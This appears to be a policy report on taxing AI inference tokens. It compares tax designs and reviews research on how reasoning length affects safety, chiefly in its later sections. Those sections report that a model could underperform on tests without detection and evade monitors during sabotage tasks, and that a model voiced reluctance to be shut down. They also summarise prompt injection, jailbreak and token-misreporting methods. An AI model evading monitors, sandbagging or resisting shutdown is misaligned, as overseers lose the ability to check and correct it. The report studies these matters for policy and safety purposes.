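| Tokens | The customer, for visible text | Tokenizer, language, treatment of reread text |
| FLOP | The cloud provider, approximately | A more efficient model |
| Chip-hours | The cloud provider | A faster chip |
| Energy | The electricity supplier | A more efficient chip or cooling system |
| Money spent | The customer and the provider | Price cuts, free services, subscriptions |

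### A fixed charge or a percentage

In May 2026, the investor Mark Cuban proposed a federal tax of less than 50 cents per million tokens. According to CryptoNewz's *Shark Tank Billionaire Mark Cuban Proposes Federal AI Token Tax*, he wanted to push operators of large models to be more efficient and to raise billions of dollars a year. Shark Tank Blog's *Mark Cuban Wants to Tax Every AI Token* describes a tax that commercial providers would pay based on their token usage. At 50 cents per million, raising $1 billion would require taxing 2 quadrillion tokens.

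Cuban's charge is a fixed amount per unit (a specific tax), while several other proposals take a percentage of price or revenue (an ad valorem tax). The AI Daily Brief reports that Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, suggested supporting displaced workers with a 10% surcharge on token charges, roughly what employers pay in payroll taxes. Osmonbekov notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested a 3% levy on revenue from model use, with the government redistributing the proceeds.

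A specific tax of s dollars per million tokens is the same as an ad valorem tax of rate a when the price is

p = s / a

If the fixed charge is s = $0.50 per million tokens and the percentage tax is a = 2% of the price, the two taxes are equal when the price is $25 per million tokens. At $1 per million, the fixed charge is 50% of the price, and at 10 cents it is five times the price.

Agent runs are close to the cheap end of this range. AISI estimates that 100 million tokens on Claude Opus cost $85, or 85 cents per million. This low average makes sense if most of the tokens are reread text billed at a discount. For a run of 50 million tokens, the table uses half of AISI's costs and assumes that the fixed charge applies to every token.

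| Model | Cost of run | Tax at 50 cents per million | Tax at 2% | Tax at 3% | Fixed charge as share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $42.50 | $25 | $0.85 | $1.28 | 59% |
| GLM-5.2 | $23.00 | $25 | $0.46 | $0.69 | 109% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.60 | $25 | $0.01 | $0.02 | 4,200% |

The percentage taxes are too small to affect whether anyone starts a run. The fixed charge more than doubles the cost of using GLM-5.2 and raises the cost of using DeepSeek V4-Pro about 43-fold, even though V4-Pro made the least progress of the three models in AISI's tests.

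The pattern can reverse on an expensive model. On Anthropic's $100,000 AES project, which used a billion output tokens, a 2% tax would be $2,000 and a 3% tax $3,000. Cuban's charge would be $500 if it applied only to output tokens. If it also applied to reread text, it could be about $59,000, because $100,000 buys about 118 billion tokens at the average price of AISI's Opus runs. A legislator who set the rate before deciding whether to count reread text would not know the size of the tax to within a factor of 100.

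Loose wording about units can cause even larger errors. Mallory McMorrow, a Senate candidate in Michigan, proposed a "modest fee" that The AI Daily Brief describes as a fraction of a cent per token. One cent per token is $10,000 per million, so even a hundredth of a cent would be $100 per million, four times the price of a $25 token package. By comparison, Cuban's rate is one twenty-thousandth of a cent per token. Tom Steyer, a candidate for governor of California, also proposed a fraction of a cent for each unit of data that large AI companies process. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* notes that he gave no figure.

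### The AI Tax and Work Protection Act

Representative Greg Casar introduced H.R. 10044, the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, on 6 August 2026. Its stated purpose is to tax "artificial intelligence token usage" and set up a Work Protection Administration in the Department of Labor (U.S. Congress, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, 2026). The House referred the bill to two committees.

Ramzanali's list of options treats a token tax and a tax on AI revenue as separate ideas, and H.R. 10044 combines them. PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary from a service that tracks legislation, explains that a company would calculate two amounts each year and pay the larger:

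tax = max(2% × V, 3% × R)

V is the fair market value of the tokens the company processes. R is what it receives for AI services, plus certain transactions with related companies. These rates apply while the U-4 unemployment rate, which includes people who have given up looking for work, is 5% or lower. Above that, both rates rise with unemployment.

The token part of the tax matters less than the bill's title suggests. A company that sells all its tokens at market prices has V = R, so it always pays the 3% of revenue. The token calculation gives the larger amount only if V is more than 1.5 times R. Suppose a company processes tokens worth $10 billion, sells half of them for $5 billion and gives the rest away through a free chatbot. The token calculation comes to $200 million and the revenue calculation to $150 million, so it pays $200 million. If it had sold all the tokens, it would have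 paid $300 million.

Casar told the New York Times, in an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: The AI Token Tax*, that taxing the higher amount stops companies from "rapidly changing the definition of a token". A percentage tax already gives a good deal of protection against that, because doubling both the size and the price of each token leaves their total value the same. The revenue calculation helps more when a company stops selling tokens and charges instead for, say, each finished piece of software.

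Leddy reports that the bill defines tokens as discrete units of data, a definition broad enough to include a model's hidden reasoning tokens. PRIA's phrase "tokens processed" also fits them. Whether the wording covers these tokens makes little difference for commercial sales, because customers pay for them and the payment counts as revenue.

Whether the tax covers internal use is less clear and matters more for risk. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) refers to the value of the tokens companies sell, which would leave out a developer's own research agents. PRIA's wording could include them, since there would be little need to estimate a fair market value if every taxed token had a sale price. But even on the broader reading, internal use would often not raise the tax. A developer with $10 billion of sales and $3 billion of internal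 inference would owe the greater of 2% of $13 billion ($260 million) and 3% of $10 billion ($300 million). It would pay $300 million, the same as if it had run no internal agents. Internal inference would raise the tax only once it was worth more than half as much as sales.

PRIA adds that the bill excludes some research and nonprofit uses. The Treasury would write the detailed rules with the Commerce and Labor departments, and could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency.

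According to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act (HB 10044) was introduced*, the tax covers companies that develop or sell access to a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others can build on. For open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, Casar's office explains that the company deploying the model pays if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. A bank that replaces clerks with such a model would pay, but the tax would not apply to a criminal gang that uses the same model to attack the bank, because the gang is not using it to reduce workforce costs.

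All of this fits the bill's stated aim of paying for jobs and offsetting the tax advantage companies gain by automating work. Casar chose to tax AI use rather than profits because he expects AI use to grow as unemployment grows. The same schedule would make little sense as a tax on catastrophic risk, because the rate would rise in a recession but not when a much more dangerous model was released.

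### Collecting a percentage at the point of sale

Irwin, Wu and Barez also want to address economic harm: lost tax revenue, lower living standards, global inequality, and the gradual loss of citizens' influence over governments that no longer depend on their work. They propose adding a percentage tax to the provider's token bill. In their example, a 10% tax on a token priced at $1 is 10 cents. The country where the customer lives would collect the money, even if the data centre is elsewhere, so that countries without AI companies also benefit. Companies below a revenue threshold would be exempt.

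They would tax only final consumption. A business that buys inference to run a chatbot for other businesses would pay nothing, which avoids taxing the same service at several stages of production. If the tax is meant to address risk, this exemption would remove much of the use it should cover. Most people who use tens of millions of tokens on one task are probably doing so for a business and would be exempt, while a consumer who asks for a recipe would still pay.

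The cloud company that runs the model would act as the auditor, in three stages:

1. It compares the provider's reported token count with its own logs, without looking inside the model. This is a black-box audit.
2. If it can't verify the count, it charges a norm rate based on the average number of tokens that this type of model uses per run. Irwin and colleagues borrow the idea from Norway, which uses norm taxes against evasion.
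3. If the norm rate also fails, the provider must show an auditor how the model generated the text. This is a white-box audit, which companies resist because it exposes trade secrets.

The norm rate could raise about the right amount of revenue while losing the information on which a risk tax depends. If 999 requests use 2,000 tokens each and one agent run uses 50 million, the average is about 52,000 tokens, and a norm rate taxes every request as if it had used that many. An ordinary user pays 26 times too much, and the agent's operator pays for about a thousandth of the tokens it used. Separate norms for chatbots and agents would reduce the error, but token use also varies very widely among agent runs.

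Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that black-box counting and norm rates are unsolved, so a government that adopted the tax now would have to start with white-box audits. They would apply the same requirements to a company that both owns the model and runs the cloud, as Google does, but that company would then produce both the log and the tax return.

A tax set as a percentage of the price doesn't encourage companies to use fewer tokens, as a fixed charge per token would. A company that fits the same text into half as many tokens and doubles the price of each one pays the same tax. The proposal treats differences between tokenizers as less of a concern than differences between languages, on the mistaken assumption that its percentage tax would encourage companies to use fewer tokens.

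### Auditing reasoning that nobody can see

A customer who receives a 500-token answer and a bill for 20,000 tokens has to trust the provider about the other 19,500. Most research on this problem is about protecting customers by detecting providers that report too many tokens.

Providers can misreport the token count even for text the customer can see. If a model writes a word as one token, the provider can report three, because both ways of splitting the word give identical text. Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, showed that charging by the token gives providers a financial incentive to do this, and built a method that overcharges customers without arousing suspicion. They propose charging by the character instead. Customers can count the characters in an answer, but not in reasoning they never receive.

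*CoIn* (2025), by Sun, Wang and colleagues, describes a way to audit hidden reasoning tokens. The provider turns each token into a numerical fingerprint and combines the fingerprints in a hash tree, which repeatedly condenses pairs of entries into shorter codes until one code stands for the whole list. Changing any entry would change the final code, so an auditor can ask for a few branches and check that they belong to the list the provider committed to, without reading all the reasoning. A second test compares fingerprints to see whether the hidden text is relevant to the answer, to catch providers that pad their reasoning with filler. The system detected inflated counts in up to 94.7% of cases.

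A tax office has the opposite problem, because a provider that wants to lower its token tax will report too few tokens. A hash tree can show that the reported tokens exist, but not that the provider reported all of them. A provider could generate 20,000 reasoning tokens, build the tree from 10,000 of them and pass the check on the count. The relevance test might detect gaps in the reasoning, though it was designed to find filler.

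Irwin and colleagues also recommend developing a way to estimate the number of hidden tokens from the question and the answer alone. Such an estimate could show that a provider's total for a month is implausibly low. It would be weaker evidence about one unusual run, since the same model can reason briefly or at length before giving the same answer. Irwin and colleagues also suggest trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a chip that can prove which program ran there. These could count tokens as the model writes them, but researchers have yet to show that this can be done cheaply and at scale. A company that runs its own hardware could avoid the check unless the government also had a register of advanced chips.

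Customers' invoices offer a simpler safeguard if the law requires the token count on the tax return to match the count on the invoice. Under a 2% tax, a provider that left $1 of tokens off both would save 2 cents in tax but lose $1 in sales. A fixed charge per token gives less protection. DeepSeek V4-Pro's tokens cost about 1.2 cents per million in AISI's runs, so a provider that left a million of them off both would lose 1.2 cents in sales and save 50 cents in tax. Any provider could also halve a fixed charge by reporting half as many tokens at twice the price, without changing what the customer pays.

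A tax set as a percentage of the price can work without an accurate count of hidden tokens, but a fixed charge per token and a tax that rises with the amount of reasoning spent on a task both require one.

### A rate meant to price risk

None of these proposals derives its rate from an estimate of harm. An invented calculation shows what that would involve. Suppose a government believes that inference creates a 1% chance each year of a disaster costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $10 billion, and that providers process 20 quadrillion taxable tokens a year. Spread evenly, the harm is

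$10 billion / 20 quadrillion tokens = $0.50 per million tokens

That rate of 50 cents per million tokens is also Cuban's upper limit. If the chance is 0.1%, the rate falls to 5 cents, and if it is 10%, the rate rises to $5. For an Opus agent run that costs 85 cents per million tokens, taxes of 5 cents, 50 cents and $5 add 6%, 59% and 588% to the cost. Experts who disagree about the probability by a factor of 100 would disagree about whether the tax should be a minor expense or should stop most agent work. Spreading the harm evenly across tokens is also wrong, because a few tokens cause nearly all of it. Diamond's rule would weight each user's harm by how much that user cuts back.

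The form of the rate is easier to settle in principle. A tax matched to harm shouldn't fall when tokens get cheaper, because a lower price doesn't make them less dangerous. If the price halves five times, a fixed charge per token that began at 2% of the price becomes 64%. That growing burden would be a serious fault in a revenue tax, but it may be correct in a risk tax. Under a percentage tax, the charge per token would fall with the price, and it would fall fastest for the cheap models that make large numbers of attacks affordable. The harm per token also rises as models improve, so a government would have to revise either kind of rate.

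Under the log-linear rule, the total tax from a flat per-token rate grows quickly relative to the capability gained. At 50 cents per million tokens, going from 2 million to 20 million tokens adds $9 in tax, and going from 20 million to 200 million adds $90 for the same gain in the success rate. A government that wanted to discourage very long runs may not need a higher rate for them, though it might still want one if it cared more about the length of operation an agent can complete.

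On these grounds, a fixed charge on compute, measured in FLOP or adjusted chip-hours, would match risk best. It would cover hidden reasoning and wouldn't depend on the tokenizer. A percentage of sales would be easier to introduce, because a tax office could collect it from existing invoices, but it would track risk only to the extent that danger and price rise together. They don't always. In AISI's figures, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5 in a simulated attack for roughly half the money, so its user would pay roughly half the tax.

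## Finding out how much extended reasoning makes models safer

A tax on inference would make long reasoning more expensive, so people would buy less of it. How much safety they would lose depends on what the reasoning is for. There is fairly good evidence that longer reasoning helps models resist manipulation, mixed evidence that it helps people monitor them, and weak evidence that it improves ordinary decisions about what to refuse.

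### Reasoning about the rules before answering

Early chatbots learned what to refuse mainly from examples of good and bad answers. In December 2024, OpenAI introduced a method called deliberative alignment. The developer trains the model on the text of its safety policies and on examples of reasoning that applies them, then rewards answers that comply. When the model receives a doubtful request, it can recall the relevant policy and use its reasoning tokens to decide whether the request breaks it. OpenAI (2024) wrote in the o1 system card, the safety report that accompanied the model, that its models "can reason about our safety policies in context".

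If this works as intended, more inference should make models safer, much as it makes them better at mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still says reasoning helps models follow policies and resist attempts to get around them. Astra also handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while refusing fewer harmless ones. But OpenAI trained the two models differently, so comparing them can't show how much of the gain came from reasoning. Measuring that requires varying the amount of reasoning within a single model.

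Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, did this with four open-weight models, using 2,500 harmful requests and 2,885 harmless ones. They counted two errors, complying with a harmful request and refusing a harmless one. A model that refused everything would avoid the first error but make the second on every harmless request, so the clearest sign of better judgement is a fall in both.

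For each request, they generated 32 answers with reasoning switched on and 32 with it switched off, then compared the majority outcome of each set. Between 70% and 97% of requests had the same outcome either way, and no model got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. With reasoning on, three of the models tended to comply more with both kinds of request, while the fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, tended to comply less with both.

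One reason is that the models mostly settle the matter before they start writing. Ri and colleagues trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, on each model's internal state at the first reasoning token. Given one case that ended in refusal and one that ended in compliance, the probe ranked them correctly 84% to 95% of the time. They also cut each piece of reasoning short at several points and had the model answer eight times from each. If q is the share of those answers that are refusals, then

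V = 4q(1 − q)

measures how undecided the model still is. V is 1 when the answers split evenly and 0 when they all agree. After only a fifth of the reasoning, the average V was already below 0.2 in every model. A split of about 95 to 5 gives that value. The last four fifths of the reasoning therefore rarely changed the decision, and forcing the models to reason beyond their natural stopping point didn't help either.

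The reasoning text often looks more thoughtful than it is. The stance changed at least once in 15% to 34% of the reasoning samples, for instance from leaning towards refusal to leaning towards compliance. Most of these changes (71% to 92%) had no statistically significant effect on the answer. The changes that did have an effect nearly always moved the answer in the direction the text suggested, so real deliberation happens, but rarely.

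Some defences try to encourage deliberation by adding safety reminders to the reasoning. The table shows the results for one of them, SafePath, which puts a short reminder at the start. The last column adds the changes in the two error rates.

| Model | Complied with harmful requests | Refused harmless requests | Net change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% → 68.2% | 6.0% → 13.5% | −11.2 |
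| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% → 30.7% | 21.2% → 49.1% | −12.0 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% → 31.9% | 38.5% → 71.9% | +18.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% → 22.5% | 44.9% → 48.8% | −0.1 |

Ri and colleagues conclude that such defences mostly make models refuse more. That has some value to a government worried about catastrophe, which might accept many needless refusals to prevent one dangerous answer. But a developer can get a similar shift from training, without paying for extra reasoning on every request. One training method cut Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful requests from 86.9% to 30.9%, though needless refusals rose from 6.0% to 44.6%.

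These models were fairly small, and the tests did not cover multi-turn conversations. Reasoning seems to matter more when the model has to work out what a request is for. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested the larger gpt-oss-120b on long texts in which the harmful aim became clear only when the model combined scattered pieces of information. Higher reasoning effort raised the share of safe responses at every text length, and the gain was larger where the aim was harder to piece together. Some responses were still unsafe at higher effort.

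The two results are compatible because a model can judge an openly harmful request almost at once but needs time to recognise an unstated harmful purpose. A competent criminal would probably hide the purpose, so these harder cases matter more for catastrophic misuse than their small share of requests suggests. However, longer reasoning does not reliably correct a model's earlier mistakes. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), reasoning that had turned harmful seldom led back to a safe final answer.

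### Resisting manipulation

AI agents read web pages, emails and files written by strangers. In a prompt injection attack, a stranger plants instructions in this material, such as an order to send private data to another address, and hopes that the agent obeys. A jailbreak differs in that the attacker is the user, who tries to get past the model's own rules.

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether longer reasoning protects against both. They used o1-preview and o1-mini, without special training against the attacks. They varied the attacker's resources and the length of the model's reasoning separately, then measured how often the attack succeeded.

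Many of the tasks were deliberately artificial, so that it was clear whether an attack had worked. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while the attacker tried to make it answer 42. Attacks succeeded more often when the attacker had more resources, but for any fixed amount of resources, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. The same happened in most tests with instructions planted on web pages. In a few settings, the success rate rose at first, probably because a model with very little time to reason could not follow the attacker's instructions.

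Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break OpenAI's content rules, without knowing how much reasoning the model was using. They found 20 successful prompts at each of five reasoning levels, and the researchers then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

| | Level 1 (least reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
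| Success of attacks found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The highest level roughly doubled the attacker's work. With 80 transferred prompts per level, the 17-point difference between the lowest and highest levels has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 31 points. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly clear, but its size is uncertain. The differences between the top three levels in the last row could easily be due to chance.

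Extra reasoning helped much less when the rules were ambiguous. An automated attacker reworded misuse requests so that answering them no longer clearly broke the rules, and it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge and the safety policy to the law. More time helps a judge apply a clear law to an unusual case, but it doesn't fix a badly written law. They also found that an attacker can sometimes get a model to reason less, which makes it easier to manipulate. A tax that made developers cut reasoning everywhere could also make models easier to manipulate.

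Later in 2025, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with between 7 and 32 billion weights. They controlled reasoning length by making a model answer at once when it reached its budget and prompting it to continue if it tried to stop early. Budgets ranged from 100 to 16,000 tokens. The slopes in the last column are based on this 160-fold increase, or about 2.2 powers of ten.

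| Test | Model | Safe at 100 tokens | Safe at 16,000 tokens | Change per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring planted instructions | QwQ-32B | about 35% | about 75% | +18 points |
| Keeping a secret | QwQ-32B | about 60% | about 80% | +9 points |
| Refusing harmful requests | Qwen3-8B | about 70% | about 70% | 0 |

The first two tests had clear rules, because the model's instructions specified what to ignore or keep secret. Harmful requests are more ambiguous, and reasoning made little difference there, as Zaremba and colleagues had also found.

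Wu and colleagues then counted a run as unsafe if the reasoning itself contained forbidden material, whatever the final answer was. Now longer reasoning made every result worse. For a 14-billion-weight version of R1 facing planted instructions, the safe share fell from about 90% to below 20%. They explain why with a short calculation. If each reasoning token has at least a probability p of being one that an attacker could exploit, the chance that at least one appears in L tokens is at least

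1 − (1 − p)^L

With p at one in 10,000, the chance is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

Whether this does any damage depends on who sees the reasoning and what actions it can trigger. A secret leaks as soon as it appears in visible reasoning, but a bad idea that the model considers and rejects may be harmless. Hiding the reasoning prevents much of the problem, but an agent that uses tools while it reasons may act on a bad step before it reaches an answer.

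The benefit also depends on earlier training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra inference adds more robustness to models already fairly robust, because they can still apply their instructions to manipulated inputs. If so, a training tax that made safety training more expensive could also reduce what users gain from longer reasoning.

By 2026, training alone could make models much more resistant to attack. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections in an internal test, up from 96.23% for earlier models, and attributes its robustness to training against an automated attacker. The failure rate fell by a factor of about 18. That is a much bigger improvement than the one the forty testers measured between o1-preview's lowest and highest reasoning levels, though the tests are too different for an exact comparison. When a model has been trained this well,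 longer reasoning has fewer failures left to prevent.

### Reading the reasoning

A model's written reasoning, which researchers often call a chain of thought, gives overseers something to inspect. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) divides its usefulness for oversight into legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed). For a monitor to catch a harmful action that requires reasoning, that reasoning has to appear in the text in a form the monitor can read. A model that can do something harmful without much reasoning may never write down anything incriminating.

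In a common test, researchers add something to the prompt that may influence the answer, such as a hint. If the answer changes, a monitor given only the reasoning has to detect the influence. If a hint changes 40 answers out of 100 and the monitor detects its influence in 30 of those 40, the detection rate is 75%.

Researchers at OpenAI found in 2025 that longer reasoning tends to be easier to monitor. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) relied on that result when it tested seven models at high reasoning effort. OpenAI's finding suggests that a developer could replace a large model that reasons briefly with an equally capable smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model's reasoning should be easier to check, but the model may cost more to run. The extra inference is known as the monitorability tax, though it is a cost of oversight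 and not a government tax.

Here is an invented example. A large model does a task with 500,000 tokens for $1. A smaller model costs a third as much per token but needs 3 million tokens, so it costs $2. The monitorability tax is $1. Real taxes on inference would increase it:

| | Large model | Smaller model | Extra cost of the smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No government tax | $1.00 | $2.00 | $1.00 |
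| 10% of price | $1.10 | $2.20 | $1.10 |
| 50 cents per million tokens | $1.25 | $3.50 | $2.25 |

The fixed charge more than doubles the price of choosing the smaller model, which is easier to monitor, because it taxes that model's cheap tokens at the same rate as the larger model's more expensive ones.

Longer reasoning isn't always easier to monitor, though. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that allowing longer responses during reinforcement learning reduced monitorability in most subject areas, perhaps because the reasoning became diffuse and repetitive. Monitors also did worse on harder problems. The length experiment used a model with only 1.5 billion weights and varied length during training, so it contradicts the OpenAI result less directly than it may seem to.

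The effect of training a model to reason more briefly is more relevant to a tax. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) found that such training mostly preserves monitorability. Where monitorability fell, the drop depended on how much the training had compressed the model's original reasoning. A model trained to use 10,000 tokens instead of 50,000 could be harder to monitor than one that has always used 2,000. Faithfulness, which the paper measures by whether the reasoning predicts the model's answers to related questions, declined more.

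Moderately shortening the reasoning may therefore weaken oversight only a little, while severely compressing it could weaken oversight a lot. A tax could also lead developers to have models do more of their reasoning in a form nobody can read, which would be worse than either.

Another worry is that newer models are getting better at controlling what they write. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) listed as an open question whether models can obscure their reasoning on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) partly answers this for Astra, which controls its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, Astra could underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the company's monitors during sabotage tasks.

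OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning. It infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. If so, long reasoning still gives monitors a fair chance of detecting evasion on the most demanding tasks. But newer models often need fewer tokens for a given task, so the range of tasks on which they can evade monitors is likely to grow, with or without a tax.

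Monitors can also watch what a model does instead of what it writes. According to Forkast, Astra is easier to monitor from its actions alone than GPT-5.6 Sol was. That makes up for some of the oversight lost when reasoning is shorter, although monitors may not detect a plan from a model's actions until the damage has begun.

Customers can't always read the reasoning they pay for. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* notes that Anthropic gives customers only a summary of the Claude 4.5 models' reasoning, so a customer's monitor has to work from the summary. Much of the oversight benefit of long reasoning therefore depends on whether the provider checks the full reasoning.

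### What safeguard models cost

Developers also run separate models solely for safety. Nearly all of this inference counts as safety spending, whereas a model's own reasoning improves capability as well as safety.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best documented case. These are models that read a conversation and estimate whether it contains forbidden material, such as help with making chemical weapons. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but raised compute costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate for harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

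To calculate that overhead, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) took 1,000 exchanges from real Claude traffic, counted the tokens each classifier would have to read and write, and estimated the cost. The classifiers that check Claude's output produce a score directly and write no tokens, so a tax on output tokens would not apply to them. A tax on every token processed would cover the text they read.

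In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) then made the system more robust and much less compute-intensive in three steps. They first combined the separate checks of input and output into one exchange classifier, which evaluates an answer together with the question that prompted it. This caught more attacks but used 50% more compute.

Next, they put a smaller classifier in front. It reads everything and passes about 10% of traffic to the larger one. The small classifier costs about a third as much to run, so per exchange the system costs

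1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

of what it would cost to run the large classifier on everything, and the small one accounts for about 77% of the total. Newer models and better software brought further savings.

Finally, they replaced the first check with a probe that reads Claude's internal state. Claude already computes that state to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation.

| System | Cost (exchange classifier = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts |
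|---|---|---|
| First-generation design | 67 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 100 | 8.8 |
| Two-stage system | 19 | 8.8 |
| Two-stage system with probes | under 2.5 | 5 |

The security figures are only a rough guide, because the testers' questions and rewards changed between rounds. Testers found one weakness in 198,000 attempts on the final system and two in 226,000 on the exchange classifier, so the figures don't establish that the final system is safer. The saving in compute is much clearer. If the first version added 23.7% to compute, the exchange classifier would add about 36%, and a 40-fold reduction would cut that to 0.9%. Anthropic estimates about 1% on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

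Under a 10% tax on inference, the tax on running the first classifiers would therefore have been about 2.4% of the model's running cost. For their successors, it would be only about 0.1%, which gives developers little reason to remove them. The history also shows that higher costs can sometimes push a developer to find a cheaper design that is just as safe, though Anthropic had reason to look for one even without a tax.

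Other safeguards use more compute because they reason. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes models that check content against a policy the user supplies, with low, medium or high reasoning effort. According to *Exstill* (2026), OpenAI's internal version is slow and uses a lot of compute, so smaller classifiers select what it examines. It sometimes runs in parallel with the conversation so that users don't have to wait. But a reasoning safeguard can't catch what the smaller classifiers fail to send it, and a check that runs in parallel may finish too late to stop an answer.

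Monitoring agents for misaligned behaviour is probably the most expensive kind of monitoring, because the monitor may have to follow hours of work to find one bad action. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's external use that involves tools, and says that this comes "with significant compute cost". As an invented example, a monitor that read everything the agent processed, at a fifth of the agent's cost per token, would add about 20%, far more than Anthropic's classifiers. This suggests why a low overhead for spotting requests about weapons doesn't show that all safeguards are cheap.

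### When longer reasoning makes behaviour worse

Reasoning can make models less reliable. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks on which models did worse the longer they reasoned. In one, the model had to count two objects after reading irrelevant mathematical statements, and longer reasoning gave it more time to try to use them. Claude Opus 4 got nearly every question right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to about 85–90% when it reasoned at length. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30%.

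The researchers also tried 15 sets of questions about safety. In one set, they asked models how they felt about being switched off. The share of answers in which Claude Sonnet 4 was willing to be switched off fell from 60% to 47% as its reasoning grew longer. For OpenAI's o3 the share rose from 72% to 76%, and for R1 it stayed between 71% and 72%.

The result for Sonnet 4 is less alarming than it sounds. Without reasoning, the model tended to deny having any preference about its survival. With a reasoning budget of 16,384 tokens, it often described a reluctance to be switched off and questioned whether the feeling was real. The longer answers may show a tendency that the model already had but the short answers didn't show, in which case less reasoning would have made the model look safer without changing it. The test also measured only stated attitudes, not whether the model would resist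 a real shutdown.

Only Sonnet 4 got steadily worse on those questions, and most of the other safety results were flat or too noisy to interpret. Gema and colleagues don't conclude that reasoning is generally harmful, but they recommend testing models at every reasoning length, because a model that behaves well after 1,000 tokens may behave differently after 16,000.

More effort doesn't always help newer models either. A correction to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 states that Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a test of running a simulated business, at high effort rather than maximum effort. Vending-Bench mainly measures capability, so this is weak evidence about safety, but it is another reason not to assume that more reasoning always makes a model better behaved. Where the last part of the reasoning doesn't improve safety, or reduces it, a tax that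 discourages that part doesn't make the model less safe.

### Estimating the safety share

A government could measure the trade-off for itself by running the same model at several reasoning lengths and plotting its capability and safety scores separately. The safety share is the part of the total improvement that comes from safety. *s1* (2025) offers a suitable measure of steepness, the average slope of a score as reasoning grows, and *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) writes it as an average over every pair of budgets. Because gains tend to follow powers of ten, it makes sense to use logarithms:

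slope = average over all pairs a < b of [f(b) − f(a)] / [log₁₀(b) − log₁₀(a)]

Here a and b are reasoning lengths in tokens and f is the score. The safety score should count both dangerous answers and needless refusals, since otherwise a model could raise its score by refusing everything. In this invented example, the safety score is the average of the share of harmful requests the model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers.

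| Reasoning tokens | Capability score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 55% | 94% |
| 100,000 | 64% | 95% |

For capability, the three pairs give slopes of 15, 9 and 12 points per tenfold increase, with an average of 12. For safety, they give 4, 1 and 2.5, with an average of 2.5. The safety share is

2.5 / (2.5 + 12) ≈ 17%

That figure depends heavily on whether the reductions are measured in percentage points or as proportions. Safety failures fell from 10% to 5%, a cut of half, while capability failures fell from 60% to 36%, a cut of 40%. Measured by the proportion of failures removed, the safety share is 50 / (50 + 40), or about 56%, rather than 17%. The proportional measure is more suitable if each remaining safety failure could be very harmful. A government should choose the measure before it sees the results, because the two shares would support quite different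 taxes.

It should also look at the part of the curve that the tax would affect. A tax that reduced reasoning from 100,000 tokens to 10,000 would lower safety by 1 point and capability by 9. A further cut to 1,000 would lower safety by another 4 points and capability by another 15. The average slope doesn't show that the second cut lowers safety four times as much as the first.

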